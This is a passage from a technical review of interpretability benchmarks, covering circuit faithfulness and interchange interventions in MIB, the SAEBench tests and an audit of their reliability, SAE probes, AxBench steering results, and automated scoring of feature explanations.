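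The information flow routes method involves no intervention. It includes an edge if the vector one node writes is very similar to the vector the next node reads. Mueller and colleagues describe the method as significantly better than random, but it did worse than random in three of the 11 combinations.

### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows which parts of a model take part in a task, but not what they represent. In the causal-variable track, the researcher begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is the method that children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry a one if necessary, then add the tens digits and the carry. The carry is the causal variable. An interchange intervention tests whether a particular part of the model represents it:

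1. Choose a base prompt, such as 17 + 75, and a counterfactual prompt, such as 23 + 34. The first sum needs a carry and the second doesn't.
2. Work through the hypothesised algorithm on the base prompt, but with the carry from the counterfactual prompt. Without its carry, 17 + 75 comes to 82 instead of 92.
3. Run the language model on the counterfactual prompt, and save the activation at the place that is supposed to hold the carry.
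4. Run the model on the base prompt, and replace the carry part of its activation with the one from the saved activation.
5. Check whether the model now answers 82.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. A good score requires a precise edit. If the researcher replaced too much, the model might answer 57, the sum of 23 and 34. If the replacement missed the carry, the answer would stay at 92.

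In step 4, the researcher has to know which part of the activation is the carry. It is unlikely to be a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes that the variable occupies a few directions in activation space, and it learns which ones. If the columns of $Q$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the base and counterfactual prompts, then the edited activation is

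$$h^* = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_c - h_b)$$

For example, suppose the base activation is $h_b = (3, 1)$, the counterfactual activation is $h_c = (1, 5)$, and the edit acts along the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The base activation has a component of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$ along this direction, and the counterfactual activation has a component of 4.6. The edit therefore moves the base activation by 2 units along the direction, to $(4.2, 2.6)$. The edited activation matches the counterfactual one along that direction and is unchanged at right angles to it.

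DAS begins with random directions. For each training pair, it makes the edit, compares the model's answer with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjusts $Q$ to bring the two answers closer. The model's weights stay fixed.

### Results for causal variables

MIB compares DAS, which learns new directions, with methods that learn which existing units of the activation to swap. These units are raw dimensions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or SAE features from Gemma Scope and a similar release for Llama. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

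For multiple choice, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The position is the better test of a method, because copying a whole vector from a late layer copies the final letter without isolating anything. These are the accuracies for position and for the carry, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

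| Units swapped | Multiple choice, Gemma | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Gemma | ARC easy, Llama | Carry, Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Raw dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
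| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS unsurprisingly comes first, as it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable in question. More attention went to the finding that SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the vector. In these columns they did worse, and for position, even swapping the whole vector beat them at the best layer. On the benchmark's project page, Mueller and colleagues note one exception, a test in which Gemma has to know a city's continent. They also describe the SAE results as highly variable, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst.

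This is fairly strong evidence against using these published SAEs to locate a variable that a researcher has already named. It is much weaker evidence about the main use of SAEs, which is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. DAS can't do that because it needs a hypothesis first.

The carry results are poor for every method, and a rough calculation makes them look worse. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer shouldn't change. An edit that did nothing would therefore be right on about a quarter of all pairs. The other half are special pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, in which only the carry differs. The predicted answer, 82, is also the answer to the counterfactual prompt, so an edit that copied everything from that prompt would succeed. A score of 65% is therefore only weak evidence of a carry variable.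 Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have one, or may represent it in a form that linear directions can't capture. The scores for Gemma are also uncertain, since its best DAS result is 69% in their paper but 35% in Arad and colleagues' table.

On the apple task, the method worked at the finer scale of individual attention heads. GPT-2 small has four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, which they could do by marking either where the name is or which name it is. Mueller and colleagues found that the best match assigned three heads to the position and one to the name itself. DAS improved on this by choosing directions within the heads, which suggests that position and name aren't cleanly divided between heads.

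### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the causal-variable track.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tested whether combining several methods gives better circuits than any one of them. In the simplest version, they averaged the scores that three kinds of attribution patching gave each edge. In another, they used those scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which edges to remove. A hybrid of the two did best. Its CPR for GPT-2 small on the apple task was 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for integrated gradients. For Qwen on multiple choice, its CMD was 0.04, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients. The gains over the best existing method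 in each case were modest, and the team reported results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen, the two smallest ordinary models.

A team led by Yaniv Nikankin kept the existing scores but changed how it used them to select edges. The team found that an edge could look helpful in one sample of prompts and harmful in another, so it resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. On eight combinations, its CMD was within 0.03 of the best baseline or better. On the ninth, Llama on multiple choice, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The third team traced complete paths from the input to the output, which worked very well for GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) and badly for Qwen on the same task (0.57).

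Arad and colleagues describe all the circuit submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which is generous given these two failures. They also conclude that there is no clear winner, which seems right. Several baselines already had a CMD of 0.03 or less on the apple task, leaving hardly any room for a clear winner there.

The gains in the causal-variable track were larger. Both methods extended DAS by passing the activation through a non-linear function, and one added a small neural network during training. On questions about cities, an extra task in MIB, the simpler method raised Llama's average accuracy from 58% to 70% for the country and from 75% to 84% for the continent. It did not improve accuracy for the carry, which stayed at 65% in the best layer.

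Arad and colleagues warn that higher accuracy may be misleading here. A sufficiently flexible function can learn to compute almost any variable itself, so it can find one even in a model that doesn't use it. Probes have the same weakness. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the directions are real. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model with random weights, or for a variable that the task doesn't need.

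The organisers kept the leaderboard open to new entries in both tracks. Researchers also report benchmark results in their own papers, so the leaderboard may not include all the best results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, tested a method called relevance patching on the circuit track with Llama 3.1, and took the scores for existing methods from the original MIB paper.

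### Models with a known circuit

A faithful circuit behaves like the model, but it may still contain the wrong edges. Testing for wrong edges requires knowing the right ones beforehand.

Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, builds a transformer from a program. The researcher writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and Tracr calculates weights that carry it out. The circuit is known exactly because the compiler built it. For example, a program might count how often the current letter occurs in a text. One attention head can attend equally to every matching letter and to a marker at the start. If there are three matches, the marker gets a quarter of the attention, and an MLP can convert that quarter into the number 3.

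Compiled models, however, are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity has its own separate place in the residual stream. A method that does well on them might still fail on a trained model.

InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers that learn their weights by training but have known circuits. The training uses interchange interventions, which replace a component's activations with those from a different input. Replacing activations in the intended circuit has to change the output as the circuit's program predicts, and replacing activations outside it has to leave the output unchanged.

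MIB's fifth model is of this type and performs the apple task. Because the edges of its circuit are known, Mueller and colleagues could score methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should give 0.5.

The ranking differs noticeably from the one for faithfulness. The version of integrated gradients that did best overall scores 0.71, the same as information flow routes, whose faithfulness was sometimes worse than random. A variant that averages gradients over activations instead of inputs scores highest, at 0.81. Exact patching scores 0.28, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others. One small model and one task can't establish which ranking to trust, but they do show that a good CMD doesn't guarantee the right edges. Adding models of this type with more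 complicated circuits would probably improve the benchmark more than adding more ordinary ones.

Even after a method finds every edge in a circuit, someone still has to work out what the edges do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test this step by asking AI agents to explain what the parts of a circuit do and how they connect.

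### Ablation, competing circuits and narrow tasks

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the parts of the model outside it. The worked example above used 0.2 for the empty circuit, roughly what replacing activations with their averages might give. In MIB, every edge of the empty circuit carries values from the partner prompt, so the output is the model's answer to that prompt. If the model prefers John on the partner prompt as strongly as it preferred Mary on the original, the empty circuit scores about −3.0. A circuit that reaches 2.4 then has a faithfulness of $5.4/6.0 = 0.90$ instead of 0.79.

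The choice of replacement values also affects which methods score well. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better) when it scored edges with partner prompts and 0.29 with averages. MIB tests circuits with partner prompts, so methods that use them have an advantage. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't involve any replacement, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). Using partner prompts is reasonable because they insert values the model really produces and a comparison needs one fixed rule, and the rankings are valid for that rule.

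The objection that different circuits can fit equally well is harder to answer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used integrated gradients and relevance patching to extract circuits from five models for six tasks, including the apple task and MIB's multiple-choice questions. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. Two circuits of 20 components with eight in common would score 0.25. The choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

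Li and Subramani also disabled each circuit to see how this affected the other tasks. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same MLP blocks, which are probably useful for almost everything. By contrast, disabling a task's individual neurons hurt that task far more than the others, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. Setting the disabled parts to zero, as these experiments did, is fairly crude, but the conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced them with averages.

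Part of this may be because Li and Subramani compared sets of components, and two tasks could use the same MLP but connect it differently. MIB had already found that circuits made of whole components do badly (0.67 for Llama on ARC, compared with 0.11 for edges on the easy questions). Backup heads also give reason to expect more than one adequate circuit. But neither of MIB's scores would show whether a circuit is made of general-purpose parts, because each score tests a circuit on only one task. MIB already has several tasks for the same model, so it could add such a test with little extra work by disabling each circuit and measuring the effect on the other tasks.

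The tasks are narrow. Each prompt has a short answer and a partner prompt that differs from it in a controlled way, and it isn't obvious what the partner of a long conversation would be. On ARC, one of the benchmark's two less familiar tasks, the gradient methods still do much better than random circuits, but their CMD for Llama is around 0.2 on the challenge questions, up from 0.01 on the apple task.

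Among the models in MIB, size seems to matter less than the task. On the apple task, plain attribution patching did no worse on Llama than on GPT-2 small, a model about 70 times smaller. This only weakly supports applying the method to much larger models, because the biggest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters and the comparison covers one easy task. Compute would not be the main obstacle, since attribution patching needs about the same number of runs however many edges a model has. A group with access to the activations and gradients of a far larger model could repeat the circuit track on it.

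## Scoring feature dictionaries and steering methods

MIB tests SAE features only on how well they locate a variable the researcher has already named. People also use SAEs to classify text, steer models and look for concepts nobody has named yet, and an SAE that suits one of these tasks may not suit another. But as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, most work on new SAE designs has judged them by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity.

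### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Two of the early measures come straight from the training objective: the reconstruction error and the average number of active entries per token. A third, loss recovered, tests whether the model can still work with the reconstruction. The researcher replaces an activation with the SAE's version of it and measures the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. If $H$ is the normal loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero, then

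$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H}$$

Suppose these losses are 2.4, 2.8 and 10.4. The score is $7.6/8.0 = 0.95$, even though a rise in loss from 2.4 to 2.8 would make a language model noticeably worse. The score is high mainly because deleting the activation raises the loss so much.

None of these measures depends on what the entries stand for. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own entry and reconstruct them all perfectly with one active entry per token, without explaining anything about the model.

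Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a less extreme version of this can happen in practice, with an SAE reconstructing activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions. They tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time and some much more common than others. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial space is more crowded than a real one (20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with perhaps 160 in 2,304).

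### Feature absorption

Optimizing for sparsity can also make the features worse. A text about pigs should activate both a "pig" entry and a "mammal" entry, since every pig is a mammal. An SAE can activate one fewer entry by including the mammal direction in its "pig" entry and leaving "mammal" inactive whenever "pig" is active. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity is better, but the "mammal" entry now means "mammal, except pigs", a problem called feature absorption. The exceptions are often arbitrary, and a researcher who uses the entry as a detector gets no warning about them.

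SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. For each letter, it trains a probe on the residual stream and uses the probe's direction $p$ as the reference. It then finds the SAE entry that best predicts the letter. If a second entry improves the prediction enough, it counts both as main entries, since an SAE may reasonably split a concept in two.

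Let $z_i$ be the coefficient of entry $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. For each test word, the benchmark adds up how much of the letter direction comes from the main entries ($M$) and how much comes from absorbing entries ($A$):

$$M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} z_i\, d_i\cdot p \qquad\quad A = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i\cdot p \qquad\quad \text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

Suppose the activation for "snake" has a component of 5 along the "starts with S" direction. If the main S entry supplies 1 and a "snake" entry supplies 3, the absorption score is 0.75. If the main entry supplies all 5, the score is 0. The benchmark averages this score over the words that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so higher is better.

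### The eight SAEBench tests

| Test | Procedure | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace an activation with its reconstruction | the model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretation | Have a language model describe an entry, then predict from the description which texts activate it | the entries have meanings that fit in a short description |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using only a few entries | known concepts match one or a few entries |
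| Feature absorption | Compare main and absorbing entries for first letters | general features have few arbitrary exceptions |
| RAVEL | Copy entries from one token to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris | one fact (the country) changes and others (the language) don't |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove entries for an unwanted clue from a biased classifier | the classifier goes back to using the intended clue |
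| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the entries for one class | only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Unlearning | Push entries for hazardous biology to negative values | the model fails questions on that subject but not on others |

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a document. For each task, the benchmark averages each entry's coefficient over the tokens of each text. It picks the $k$ entries whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on them, and measures its accuracy on new texts. The main results use $k=1$.

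SCR starts with a classifier that learned from misleading data. In one case, all the professors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. The benchmark finds the SAE entries most relevant to gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. If $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are its accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, then

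$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

An improvement from 60% to 75%, when 90% is possible, gives a score of 0.5.

TPP needs no misleading data. The benchmark trains one classifier for each of several classes, removes the dictionary entries for one class, and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for that class's classifier minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "accountant" entries lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 3 points on average, the score is 0.17.

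For unlearning, the benchmark tries several settings and discards any that noticeably harm the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography. The score comes from the remaining setting that most harms the model's biology answers. The test is narrow because Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets for it to be used.

### Where the old and new rankings part

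Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three widths and sparsities from about 20 to 1,000 active entries. The full set of tests takes just under two hours per SAE on a consumer GPU, plus some initial setup.

With fewer than 100 active entries on Gemma, BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of tokens, scored best on loss recovered. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the smallest has to learn general concepts. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active entries, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), an advantage that a comparison of only reconstruction and sparsity would have missed.

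The original SAE design scored worst on loss recovered, but with more than 200 active entries it scored best of all on one-entry probing.

Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretation scores. However, they worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and worsened SCR in most designs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to about a million entries, followed the same pattern. A researcher who picks the widest published SAE because it reconstructs best may therefore get more features with hidden exceptions.

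On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which may not represent concepts such as professions clearly enough for the tests to work.

### How noisy the new scores are

The newer tests measure more relevant properties, but some do so badly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench scores. Chanin had also helped to build the benchmark. The first check was to score one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds and calculate how far apart two single scores have to be before the difference means anything:

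| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, one entry, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one entry, original five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 entries removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 entries removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For this version of TPP, an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a researcher could trust the ranking.

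Chanin also scored SAEs at many points during training to check whether the tests measure the right thing, which repeating them can't show. With 500 entries removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 entries removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin used artificial data with known features, so the comparison could include a perfect SAE built from them. SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing tracked true quality much better, but its scores were often so close to perfect that they barely separated good SAEs from mediocre ones.

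Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which removes two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won. The win on absorption still stands, since the audit didn't cover that test, and so do the wins on sparse probing and RAVEL. The broad conclusion that Matryoshka SAEs are better than their reconstruction suggests still seems safe. Small improvements to a design are harder to establish. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants, only seven of 34 scores showed differences that could be distinguished from random variation in training, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. Reconstruction error is the most stable score available, which probably helps explain why people still rely on it.

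### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a method related to DAS scored 0.87.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison with ordinary methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, which Chanin's preferred version of sparse probing also uses. On each dataset, they compared probes trained on up to 128 SAE features with five standard classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B.

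With 113 datasets and many SAEs, some SAE probe will score best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

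The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. But SAE probes didn't improve results on average with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. The probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

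An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text instead of only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a simple form of attention, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

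Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Google DeepMind got a similarly negative result on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

### AxBench: detecting and steering with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Its concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that express it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses that don't. The test texts include harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

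The simplest method, difference of means, needs no training at all. If $P$ is the set of activations from texts with the concept and $N$ the set from texts without it, its vector is

$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h\in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h\in N} h$$

The product $h\cdot w$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $w$ to $h$ steers the model toward the concept.

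To score steering, the benchmark gives the model ordinary instructions and steers it while it answers. A language-model judge then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The benchmark combines three marks using their harmonic mean, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a steering vector can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The right steering strength varies a lot between concepts, so the benchmark tries 14 strengths on five instructions and scores the best one on five others.

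These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma 2 2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
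| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single vector for detection and steering together.

The SAEs did very badly at steering, with an average score of 0.165. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of the answers scored zero. Difference of means was better, winning about 60% of direct comparisons with SAEs, but it also failed most of the time. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.16.

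The detection results are less damaging to SAEs. When Wu and colleagues chose the best feature for each concept using the training texts rather than the labels, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from bad labels, not missing features. The detection test may also be too easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so much of what the better methods detect could be vocabulary typical of GPT-4o-mini's writing about a concept.

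Methods that detect concepts well don't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, and choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering.

### A partial reversal for SAE steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from Gemma Scope features by choosing and labelling them differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They excluded rare tags and features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. These features did worse than prompting, but on several forums they steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6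 on that model.

The LoRA and new SAE scores can't be compared directly, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts and the SAE scores from popular forum topics. Prompting also scored higher on the forum topics, which suggests that they are easier. Choosing a separate steering strength for each feature probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen present this as an improvement on AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they too chose the strength separately for every concept.

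The selection of pairs probably explains why Jørgensen and Hansen's scores were higher than AxBench's. When they steered with random features and those features' Neuronpedia labels, their scores were close to AxBench's. AxBench starts with a concept and requires a feature that matches it, whereas they searched a whole dictionary for the features that best matched any tag. Their result is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that labelled data can identify them, but much weaker evidence that an SAE will contain a good steering feature for the concept someone needs.

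They also found answers that clearly included the right topic but that the judge scored zero. Such errors would lower every method's scores, and nobody has shown that they affect SAEs more than other methods.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

A score means little if an SAE can get it without finding anything the model learned. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by training SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, which has no learned concepts to find. The SAEs for the real model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretation. A high automated interpretation score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features reflect anything the model learned.

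Korznikov and colleagues used a real model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns. In another, the encoder's weights stay random. In a third, the decoder can learn, but each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

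| Version | Variance explained | Automated interpretation | Sparse probing, one entry | RAVEL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, even with only three training runs each. Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Their summary reports baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs, but the two baseline scores come from different versions of the baseline, and neither version does well on both tests.

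The version with the best scores is also not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept, so the decoder can still learn directions much closer to a concept than chance would produce.

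The random encoder is a fairer null test for probing, because the encoder determines when each entry is active. Its score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing single raw dimensions of the same layer. By this measure, training improves the features by only about 0.08, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. New SAE designs should have to clearly beat these baselines, as Korznikov and colleagues propose, because trained dictionaries so far score only slightly higher than partly random ones.

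### Discovery and detection

Defenders of SAEs can object to most of these tests, as they can to MIB's, that a benchmark of known concepts can't measure an SAE's ability to suggest new ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with labelled concepts examine only a small fraction of each SAE's entries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concepts in advance, and suggest that these methods and SAEs could complement each other.

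Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this argument by using SAE features to look for unknown faults in their datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which were in fact ungrammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the label on 25% of 1,000 examples. In a second dataset, which contains human and ChatGPT texts, the best feature responded mostly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style.

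Ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both faults. Its disagreements with the grammar labels picked out mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran the other classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's one advantage was that its single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, possibly because a classifier with one input has less capacity to learn wrong labels.

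This tests the reply but doesn't settle the question. The researchers found both problems with SAEs first, then went back to the ordinary probes knowing what to look for. They might not have looked otherwise, especially since Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples for SAE features, while someone has to collect the examples for a new probe. Both datasets also came with labels, so these experiments don't cover unlabeled data, where the case for discovery is stronger.

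Artificial data offers a more direct test, because researchers can count how many features an SAE finds without being told about them. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the SAEs found the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones, which people are least likely to have thought of already. The features an SAE finds may also depend on chance. Chanin cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features.

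When a researcher can already name a concept and give examples of it, the evidence favours a simple probe for detection and a prompt for steering. An SAE is easier to justify earlier, as a source of hypotheses. After finding a possible concept through an SAE feature, the researcher can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which would also reveal exceptions like the missing pigs.

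## Scoring explanations written in words

Bad labels caused most of the SAEs' weakness at detection in AxBench. Dictionaries have far too many features to label by hand, so the labels come from automated interpretation, in which one language model writes and scores explanations of another model's components. Automated interpretation describes what a feature, neuron or attention head does in general, whereas natural language autoencoders describe one activation at a time.

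### From activating texts to an explanation

The most common open implementation is Delphi, a library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second model, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B), 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. A third model, the scorer, then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other excerpts.

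An explainer given only the excerpts with the strongest activations tends to write a short, specific explanation that misses the feature's weaker uses. Excerpts from the whole range of activations give better coverage, but the explanation can become too broad to be informative. Some features have no excerpts to show the explainer. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 entries, 15% were not active anywhere in the 10 million tokens.

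EleutherAI estimated that Llama 3.1 could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation with Llama 70B costs at least $3,600 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

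In detection, the scorer only has to say whether the feature is active somewhere in an excerpt. Take the SAE entry that means "mammal, except pigs", and suppose the explainer has called it "mentions of mammals". The scorer reads ten excerpts where the entry is active and ten where it isn't:

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entry active | 9 | 1 |
| Entry inactive | 2 | 8 |

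One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two rows:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9}{10} + \frac{8}{10}\right) = 0.85$$

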